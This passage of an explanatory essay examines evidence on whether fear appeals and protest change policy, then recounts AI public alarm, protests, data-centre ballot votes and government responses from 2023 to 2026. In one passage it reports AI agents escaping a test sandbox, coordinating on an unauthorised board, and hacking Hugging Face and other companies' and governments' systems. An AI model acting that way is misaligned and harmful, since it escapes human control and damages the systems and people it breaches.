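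Solar panel prices fell partly because of policy, since manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply by selling a great many of them. Germany created much of the early market with a law of 2000 that guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and China then subsidised enormous factories. The German government that passed the law included the Greens, a party that had grown out of the protests against nuclear power and missiles. Those protesters may therefore have done more for solar power than the school strikers, although most of the progress over the next twenty years came from engineers, Chinese officials and commercial competition.

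The benefit has also been harder to reverse. Solar panels and batteries made up most of the generating capacity that American companies added in 2025, even though Congress withdrew many of the subsidies for them that year. Some developers, however, were hurrying to qualify before the deadline.

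## What studies of many movements find

A writer can find a case to support almost any view of protest. People near Semipalatinsk helped close a nuclear test site, while millions of protesters in Western Europe failed to keep out American missiles. Researchers try to avoid this problem by comparing many messages, years or movements. Psychologists have tested whether frightening people makes them act, and sociologists and political scientists have tested whether governments respond to public action.

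### From fear to action

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a large review of fear appeals, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments ran between 1962 and 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Some people got a frightening message, while others got a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about 61% of the people who got the frightening message scored above the average for those who didn't, compared with the 50% expected if the messages had no effect.

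Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would protect them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that appeals without this reassurance still worked, though some older theories predicted they would backfire. Fear appeals were also better at promoting one-off actions, such as getting a vaccination, than habits such as exercise.

A later review by Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, covered 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. It found that messages had more influence when they said the recommended action would work, but that telling people they were capable of taking that action made no detectable difference.

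That is awkward for political campaigners because a tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but a letter to a senator protects nobody unless thousands of other people write and the Senate then acts. Almost anyone can write the letter, but there is no guarantee that it will work. Many Americans had a similar doubt about the bomb in 1946.

The experiments have other limits as evidence about alarm. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 review included a direct measure of how afraid people were, so the review is mainly about frightening messages, not fear itself. Many studies also measure only what people say they intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, and only one measured behaviour. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

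Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report the best test on climate change in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to do one of 11 short exercises or read a passage from a literary text. One exercise, meant to make people feel bad about climate change, increased their willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other exercise.

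Participants could then take on a more demanding task, the tedious work of screening up to eight pages of numbers, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed. No exercise increased the number of trees, and the gloomy one appeared to reduce it. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers accounted for how long the exercises took.

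The gloomy exercise also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Another comparison of many messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour.

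Researchers looked for a new wave of activism after "The Day After" and did not find one. Such a wave could have mattered even if the film did not change the average person. If a film reached 100 million viewers and turned one in a thousand into an activist, it would create 100,000 activists, and no opinion poll would detect them.

### How long attention lasts

Even a successful alarm may not hold the public's attention for long. In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first, few people notice a problem. In the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", the public discovers the problem and believes society can solve it. People then realise how much a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a long period of occasional attention. Downs stressed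 that the problem usually remains largely unsolved when attention fades.

Downs relied on his impressions of the environmental movement, not on a statistical test. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two thirds of the changes in environmental organisations, for example, came in the 1970s or early 1980s. Government activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it.

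Activity then declined, but in the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood made the comparison, it was still on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Once an agency exists, its staff and the people it serves have reasons to defend it. Some of the later activity may have been reorganisation that left policy unchanged, since moving an office counts the same as founding one.

This helps explain why Britain's Committee on Climate Change could recommend net zero eleven years after the Big Ask. But a policy that has people to defend it can still be cut, as the Inflation Reduction Act was.

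### Giugni's test of three movements

In *Useless Protest* (2007), one of the most direct tests of whether protest changes policy, the sociologist Marco Giugni studied the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. He used "antinuclear" to mean opposed to nuclear power, and counted the nuclear freeze campaign as part of the peace movement.

He counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times, including rallies, blockades and violence. He measured policy mostly through budgets, because counting laws would give a cosmetic law the same weight as a transformative one. For the ecology movement, he used the Environmental Protection Agency's share of federal spending and the environment's share of state budgets. For the antinuclear movement, he used nuclear power's share of electricity and the number of construction permits for new plants.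 For the peace movement, he used defence's share of federal spending.

Giugni then compared the protests in each year with the change in policy the year after. He tested three possibilities:

- **Direct effect:** protest changes policy without outside help.
- **Indirect effect:** protest first wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy.
- **Joint effect:** protest changes policy only when politicians or the public already support the cause.

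He measured political support by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and by politicians' public statements in favour of each cause. He measured public opinion by polls on whether the government spent too little on the environment or too much on defence, and whether the country should build more nuclear plants.

To test protest and support jointly, he multiplied the number of protests by the measures of support. The table gives the results for protest alone and for protest multiplied by both supportive statements and public opinion.

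| Movement | Policy one year later | Protest alone | Protest with allies and public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | EPA share of federal spending | 0.02 | 0.66 (significant) |
| Ecology | Environmental share of state spending | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| Antinuclear | Nuclear share of electricity | −0.31 | −0.44 (weakly significant) |
| Antinuclear | Construction permits | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Peace | Defence share of federal spending | 0.45 (weakly significant) | 0.29 |

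A figure of 0.66 means that when the combined measure was one standard deviation higher, the next year's growth in the EPA's share averaged 0.66 standard deviations higher. Ecology campaigners wanted positive figures, and the other two movements wanted negative ones. "Weakly significant" means that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce a result at least that strong in up to one test in ten.

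Protest alone had no detectable effect in the direction campaigners wanted. The only significant result was that defence spending grew faster after years with more peace protests. Reagan's military build-up, not the protests, caused this increase. It had prompted the protests and was still raising the budget a year later.

There was also no evidence that protest changed policy indirectly. Protest did not shift public opinion, and only the peace movement's protests led politicians to make more supportive statements. Those statements did not reduce defence spending. Similarly, the freeze campaign affected Reagan's language more clearly than his weapons budget.

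Only the joint test produced evidence that the movements had an effect. Ecology protests seemed to help when politicians were speaking up for the environment, and antinuclear protests when the public opposed new nuclear plants. Giugni concludes that protest has at best a moderate influence and needs outside support.

Even that modest conclusion has weak support. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each test, and only 16 for the combined ecology and antinuclear results in the table. Of his 25 joint tests, six were at least weakly significant, where chance alone would produce two or three. One of the six, for the peace movement, was in the wrong direction. The five favourable results concern only two outcomes, the EPA's budget share and nuclear electricity.

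Multiplying protest by political support creates another problem, because the product can rise when politicians make more supportive statements, even if nobody protests more. Researchers normally separate these effects by also including protest and support as separate measures in the calculation. Giugni had too few years of data to do this, and he acknowledges that leaving out the separate measures can bias the results.

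A dangerous event can also cause both the protest and the policy change. Antinuclear protests peaked after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. The accident could have discouraged electricity companies from using nuclear power even if nobody had marched. A review of Giugni's 2004 book, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, raises the same problem.

Giugni's one-year test could not have found some of the effects the historical record suggests. A defence budget would not show that Reagan had reopened arms talks, or that four years of protest had helped to bring about a testing moratorium. Still, these weaknesses do not mean that Giugni missed a large effect of protest.

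### Laws instead of budgets

Studies that count laws tend to find that protest has more effect. The sociologist Jon Agnone examined 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. According to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), protest did more than working inside the system to get these bills passed, and a Democratic majority in Congress also helped a great deal.

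Agnone later extended the study to 1998. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) reports his estimate that each additional protest covered in the New York Times raised the likelihood of environmental legislation by 1.2%. He also found that protest and favourable public opinion had more influence together than separately. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in such findings, though its review also includes some less favourable findings.

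Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule found that environmental protests between 1961 and 1990 led to more congressional hearings but had little influence on what Congress finally did. *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010), a study of the same period, found that all kinds of activity helped, but that the growth of national organisations mattered most. This makes it harder to treat Agnone's earlier result as evidence that protest works better than institutional advocacy.

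Protests may lead to hearings more easily than to laws, because a committee chairman can call a hearing without a majority in either house, and a hearing doesn't require anyone to fund a policy. Knopf's findings on arms control are similar, but there are exceptions. In Belgium between 1993 and 2000, each extra peaceful demonstration was associated with a 0.8% increase in how often ministers discussed the issue and a 1% increase in laws on it, according to the Climate Emergency Fund.

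The kind of protest may also matter. The same review describes a study by Doug McAdam and Yang Su of congressional votes on the Vietnam War from 1965 to 1973. Large demonstrations led to more votes on the war, but not to more votes for peace. Disruptive protests, often involving violence or damage to property, made Congress more likely to vote for peace but seemed to slow the pace of voting. This suggests that the biggest protests don't always have the most influence, but the study covers only one war, in which American soldiers were dying.

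Reverse causation affects most of these studies, since people may protest because they think a law is about to pass. One way around this is to use the weather, which affects turnout, as Fabel and colleagues did in Germany. Andreas Madestam and colleagues had already used rain to study the Tea Party rallies of April 2009, and found that larger rallies made the local member of Congress vote more conservatively over the next two years. This is some of the best American evidence that protest changes how politicians vote, and it comes from a movement that helped defeat a climate bill.

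Campaigns against individual projects seem to do fairly well. Leah Temper and colleagues studied several hundred movements against fossil fuel projects around the world. Among the disputed projects, 28% of coal projects were cancelled or delayed, and 39% of pipelines were stopped, were suspended or lost key investors. But some of those projects would have failed without opposition, and the figures include no comparison with unopposed projects.

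The most favourable figures come from a survey by Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) of research published in leading journals between 2000 and 2009. By the Climate Emergency Fund's count, 50 of the 54 movements in those studies had some positive influence, and 38 had a moderate or strong one. This is not a 93% success rate for movements in general, because many of the studies were about labour, civil rights and other large movements, which scholars study partly because they achieved so much.

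### Whose opinions governments follow

Premise 2 depends on politicians caring what the public wants. In the United States, federal policy matches the majority's preference about two thirds of the time, and changes in opinion and policy go in the same direction about as often. This doesn't prove that public opinion influences policy, because politicians can also persuade the public.

The issues researchers study may also make governments look more responsive than they are. Pollsters usually ask about subjects people already care about, but on some issues the public has no opinion for politicians to follow. Burstein, a sociologist, therefore took a random sample of policy proposals in Congress, including ones most people had never heard of.

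The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page raised a more serious challenge when they found that the opinions of Americans on average incomes had almost no separate connection with whether the government adopted a policy, once they accounted for what the richest Americans and organised interests wanted. Critics reply that rich and average Americans agree on most policies, so their influence is hard to separate. Grossmann and Isaac (2022) ask in *Oligarchy or Class War* whether both parties favour the rich and business interests in the same way.

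The influence of the rich does not easily explain why the nuclear freeze failed, since support for it varied little by income. But arms manufacturers had an obvious interest in its failure.

Some studies find that protest directly affects policy, but Giugni reports that, according to work by Burstein and April Linton, these effects shrink or disappear once researchers account for public opinion. Public opinion may have caused both the protests and the laws. But if protest changed policy by changing people's minds, controlling for opinion would hide a real effect. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence on whether protest changes opinion, and Giugni's American data show no such change.

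Better data may not settle the matter quickly. Burstein's *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* reviewed 25 major journals from 2000 to 2018 and found tests of 19 theories about how advocates influence policy. Most of these theories share much the same explanation, that politicians respond because they worry about elections, but researchers have developed them separately for different kinds of groups.

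### The 3.5% claim

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. In the original data, no campaign failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Campaigners often say that a movement will win once it reaches that share, but few campaigns ever became so large, and Chenoweth has since acknowledged exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising.

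In the United States, 3.5% of the population is now about 12 million people. The 1982 march in New York drew at most 0.4% of the US population, and Germany's largest climate strike drew about 1.7% of Germany's. But neither movement was trying to bring down the government. A dictator may fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, while an elected government can refuse to pass a law and keep governing.

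The Big Ask won most of what it wanted after about 0.3% of the British public contacted their MPs. Germany's much larger strike coincided with a carbon price that the strikers considered far too low. Chenoweth's figure is useful evidence about revolutions, but there is no good reason to treat it as a threshold for climate laws or arms treaties.

### Which conditions recur

The condition that recurs most often when movements influence policy is support from people already in power. Giugni found this for the ecology movement, and the Climate Emergency Fund reports that Johnson and colleagues found protest most influential when groups were also working inside institutions. The historical cases fit the pattern, from Senator McMahon in 1946 to David Cameron in 2006. The pattern is fairly reliable, but it does not show how much the protesters contributed. In Giugni's data, environmental spending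 grew faster when Democrats held more seats, even without accounting for protest.

Military policy seems especially hard to influence. Giugni expected this, because a government can't control what its rivals do and regards defence as one of its core interests. Of the three movements he studied, only the peace movement had no favourable result. Amenta and colleagues also found that movements struggle on military matters and wherever a lot of money or power is at stake. The history of the European missiles fits this pattern. The finding is not firm, however, because it depends on a few movements and on measures such as the defence budget, which most antinuclear campaigners were not mainly trying to cut.

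The evidence on public opinion is weaker. Agnone found that public opinion strengthened the effect of protest, while Giugni found this clearly only for nuclear power. Giugni's polls recorded what people wanted, not how much they cared, but he also tried two measures of salience and found no effect on policy.

These conditions may not apply outside the United States. The University of Geneva's *Social Protest and Policy Change* describes how Giugni also collected data on Italy and Switzerland, using one newspaper in each country to count protests. He found that allies and public opinion did not work the same way there. Most of the other studies cover only the United States, and none of the studies of laws and budgets described here tests how protest in one country affects another's government.

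## 2023 to 2026: public alarm about AI and what governments did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring AI researchers were running a campaign much like the atomic scientists'. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

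In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These executives were selling the technology they warned about, unlike the physicists who warned in 1945 about the atomic bomb they had helped build.

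Governments responded within months. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. Days before the summit, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before most people had heard of these models.

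In a Pew survey in August 2023, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI. But hardly anyone was protesting, and Sunak and Biden were hearing mainly from scientists and company heads. These early measures are therefore better evidence that expert warnings can influence governments than that public alarm can.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of very expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Polls, some commissioned by the bill's supporters, had found that most people favoured it, but Newsom had little reason to think voters would punish him for the veto.

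President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that worrying about safety would not win the AI race. In July, however, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

That result exaggerates how much senators agreed. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Republican governors, state attorneys general, musicians and child-safety groups opposed it because they wanted to keep existing laws or get new ones. Fear of superintelligence had little to do with their opposition. That October hundreds of public figures petitioned for a ban on research towards superintelligence, but no law resulted. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*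 (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among them.

### Marches, breaches and a resignation

Protests against AI were still tiny at the start of 2026. In late February about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* The organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including people at a public discussion afterwards. PauseAI, an international group that has campaigned since 2023 for a halt to frontier AI development, had drawn only a few dozen people to a protest the previous summer.

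PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group. Frieda Lurken, one of Pull the Plug's founders, had also helped found Extinction Rebellion. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. It says on its *About Us* page that it is not anti-AI. A government could set up such an assembly or pause AI without doing the other.

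On 21 March campaigners in San Francisco held what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Some speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people the reporter met feared that AI would take over the world.

The movement got its focusing events that summer. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from the closed system where the company was testing their hacking skills. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

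Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent had also discovered their agents hacking, according to Trager (2026) in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay. The agents had broken into the systems of their own companies, outside businesses and governments.

Then people inside the AI companies spoke out. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who runs safety stress tests at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote two days later that this might happen and that "we need to slow down". Employees also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By 14 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for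 slower progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that people could lose control of the future.

PauseAI's records are unusually direct evidence of what alarmed people enough to volunteer. *Pull the plug*, a Guardian story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face breach, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Coxon's resignation therefore brought in far more people than the breach did, although the breach probably made his warning easier to believe. But signing up takes a minute, and 681 people is not many for a federation of groups in 17 countries.

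A 28-year-old bartender called Emma joined Pull the Plug after the breach and Coxon's resignation. She filmed two other members unfurling a banner at a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Emma told the Guardian she wanted to show people that they weren't powerless. Most viewers of "The Day After" had not believed that about themselves.

### The walkout and the parents

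The protest held in the most places was the National Walkout to Freeze AI, on 20 October. Irreplaceable, the American group that organized it, told supporters that after a million people filled Central Park in 1982, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." That account leaves out the five years between the march and the 1987 treaty.

Organisers expected walkouts in more than 50 places, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. France 24 later reported protests in more than 50 cities, as cited in UA.News' *В более чем 50 городах США прошли протесты против развития ИИ*. Neither report gives a national head count, so the turnout cannot be compared with that of 1982. Local reports describe rallies outside public buildings and students leaving classes.

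The walkout's supporters shared one slogan but had many grievances. At Florida A&M University, students talked about surveillance and software that rejects job applications. In Boston, the head of the state teachers' union wanted "schools, not screens", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes an organiser outside Colorado's utilities commission who asked for a freeze on AI and also a statewide moratorium on data centres. A state government could impose the moratorium but has no power to freeze AI.

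Parents campaigned more narrowly, against AI in schools. On 11 November they and their children rallied outside Google's New York headquarters, and similar groups met in six other cities. Eight days earlier, Google had announced that it would switch off its AI tools for schools by default and let administrators turn them on. New York City had imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many of its younger pupils, according to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026). A coalition of parents wanted a two-year moratorium covering every grade.

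Google acted before the rallies and a day before a family sued it over harm its chatbot allegedly did to a 13-year-old girl, so neither the rallies nor the lawsuit can have caused the change. Earlier complaints from parents and the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles, both Google customers, are more likely causes.

On 30 November Semafor reported the new freeze campaign that prompted Rothman's article. Pull the Plug arranged a London march for 5 December. Its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, privacy and environmental damage, but not extinction, the danger that had led Emma to get involved.

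### Who paid

Opponents of these groups suspect astroturfing, in which a hidden sponsor pays for a campaign that looks like a popular movement. Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members in October, is the obvious target because it describes itself as a grassroots group set up by ordinary people, but organisers told the Guardian that it had an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Several other campaigns against faster AI development also get money from people in technology.

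Critics also accuse AI companies of spreading fear themselves. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get rules that would suit it. Anthropic did lobby for regulation, but its employees have also embarrassed it. Coxon's resignation, two months before the company sold shares to the public, had no obvious benefit for it.

Paying organisers doesn't create the fear they work with. Pull the Plug's secret funding matters more for who chooses its demands, which members can't judge without knowing who the funder is. PauseAI discloses more. Its appeal for support, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, reports that the group had spent or raised about $600,000 since 2023, though it had some reason to present itself as thrifty to potential supporters.

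In February the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign for AI regulation. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) gives its cost as $8 million. A bereaved mother who had sued a chatbot company spoke for the campaign, and the institute's announcement emphasised safety, privacy, jobs and health care.

The industry had far more to spend. Leading the Future, a political fund, said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes an offshoot of the fund, Build American AI, that would advertise for federal rules in place of state ones. The offshoot doesn't have to name its donors, so the complaint about hidden money applies to both sides.

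The two largest networks of AI funds spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, about 80 times PauseAI's total for three years. They then mostly stopped, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Intercept's reporter attributes the pullback to the unpopularity of AI and data centres. The networks' spending did defeat one of the candidates they targeted, but by October the industry's support could evidently hurt a candidate.

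Groups critical of the AI industry were now threatening or courting both parties. In October, Guardrails Action told candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A week later, the conservative-led Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The nuclear freeze had united voters of both parties behind a one-sentence demand. These groups share a dislike of the industry, but progressives would probably not campaign for visa restrictions.

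### Concern and salience

Most Americans tell pollsters they are wary of AI. In an NBC survey from early 2026, 46% viewed it negatively and 26% positively. In another survey, cited by France 24, 71% expected AI to lead to job losses. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put children's safety ahead of the AI industry's growth.

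It is harder to establish how much AI matters to voters, and the evidence conflicts. HR NEWS reported just before the midterms that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. A few days later, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

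The exit poll named the subject, which encourages people to say it mattered, and they could say the same of several other subjects. It also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% would include someone who voted against a candidate because of an electricity bill as well as someone afraid of extinction. The figure shows that AI had become an election issue, which it had not been in 2024, but not that fear of superintelligence decided many votes.

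Campaigners have looked for the message that moves people most. In one test on 1,063 respondents, appeals about jobs and children mobilised people more than appeals about extinction. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat. These are only survey answers, but the parents' rallies and the local complaints at the October walkout are consistent with them. The main evidence against them is the week of Coxon's warning. Warnings of extinction may attract a few hundred committed volunteers while most of the public worries about work and school.

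Few people have committed to march over the fear of extinction alone. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay by a supporter, complained that little more than 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the subject.

PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told its organisers that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. The group has an interest in telling this story because it promotes itself as able to build that support, but it is believable that a sympathetic politician would wait for a movement before acting.

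### Counting the data-centre votes

The clearest public decisions about AI in 2026 concerned data centres, which hold the computers that train and run AI models. Large ones use as much electricity as a city. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of measures about data centres.

Reports give different counts of the local data centre measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written after counting had finished, lists 41, and voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. Engadget counted 45 the morning after the election. The Ohio Capital Journal counted 47, as quoted in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Ballotpedia's list of at least 50, cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), covers the whole year.

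The trackers disagree partly because they differ on what counts as one measure, most clearly in Ohio. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 18 communities that voted. Wilmington voted separately on four plots of land, which brings the number of measures to 21, the total in WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Piqua and Urbana also voted to remove officials who had backed data centres, and counting those recalls would raise the total further.

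All 21 Ohio measures were local. Ohio has no outright ban on data-centre construction, although Talking Points Memo (2026) refers to one. Campaigners are still collecting signatures for a statewide amendment, which they hope to put to voters in 2027. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is also misleading, because the article itself reports that voters in Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry.

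Many of the limits were also milder than a full ban. Eleven of the Ohio measures were described as bans, and they won an average of 73% of the vote, but eight of them apply only to data centres above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts, which is roughly what 20,000 American homes use. Only Granville, Hubbard and Upper Sandusky prohibited data centres of every size. A measure in Maine was a 180-day pause, and the village of Perry, Ohio, wanted developers who receive tax breaks to post a bond guaranteeing the jobs they had promised.

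Harwood's residents stood to lose money by restricting a data centre already under construction, and they voted against doing so. About 430 people voted, and three quarters of them rejected an extra review for large industrial projects after the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it. The Straits Times' *US midterms* quotes a councilman who feared that the developer would take its site and its taxes out of the town.

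### Bills, water and votes

Local concerns explain these results better than alarm about AI does. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans published by Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. WVXU's reporter in Ohio heard mostly about electricity prices, noise, water and secretive officials.

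Opposition to data centres also began well before the events of summer 2026, and before people had heard of Coxon. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes a count by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. According to the count, local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion in the ten months to March 2025. In the next three months, it blocked eight projects and delayed nine, worth $98 billion in total, though a construction boom also meant there was more to oppose. Families near Boston objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in the 1960s for similarly local reasons.

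The votes will probably stop some future projects in the places that held them, but they will do less to projects already approved, because state law often protects a developer's existing permits. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Data Center Watch's count of 17 projects in three months, unless Tom's Hardware counts only formal bans on projects that were well advanced. On either count, the industry as a whole kept growing. Companies were also considering sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the new caps.

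Larger restrictions may follow. New York has suspended construction of large data centres for a year, which Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium* calls the first such measure by any state. The governors-elect of Ohio and Texas, both Democrats, have also proposed moratoriums.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of their candidates had campaigned hard against data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. But people also take their opinions from candidates they already like, and the president's party usually loses seats at midterms. The issue probably helped the Democrats in Ohio, but it can't account for a majority of more than 80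 seats in the House.

### State laws on AI models

California and New York have passed the main American laws aimed at catastrophic risks. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Protest had little influence on either law, and the 2026 incidents had none, because legislators had passed both by the end of 2025. SB 53 grew out of a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed, and Anthropic endorsed it. The companies that had fought the first bill could accept a law that required them to publish information but not to build in a shutdown. This looks like a bargain among legislators, experts and companies. The public contributed a general wish for regulation, which made it awkward for Newsom to veto everything.

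Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, added child safety provisions to a similar transparency bill. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that the Trump administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill, although Trump's voters strongly supported such rules.

### The accord, China and the company pauses

The federal government relied mostly on voluntary requests to deal with the most powerful models. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computers. The White House had no legal power to enforce the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". No campaign had asked for this restriction, but the administration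 was worried about what the model could do and about having enough computing power for its own use.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, unenforceable agreement that promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Guardian noted that Trump wanted companies to "self-police" despite widespread calls for binding rules, some of them from the companies.

The July breach and the September warnings are the most likely reasons for the accord. Protest was a much weaker pressure, since PauseAI was still celebrating 681 sign-ups in a week and the walkout was three weeks away. But Trump also faced an election in five weeks, and 72% of voters had just told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that they would oppose a new data centre nearby. He may have wanted something to show voters. These motives can't be separated without records of what his advisers said. He conceded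 very little compared with what campaigners and some companies had demanded.

The talks with China have a similar history. By 14 September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 25 September). Trager calls the two governments' safety efforts weak and sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

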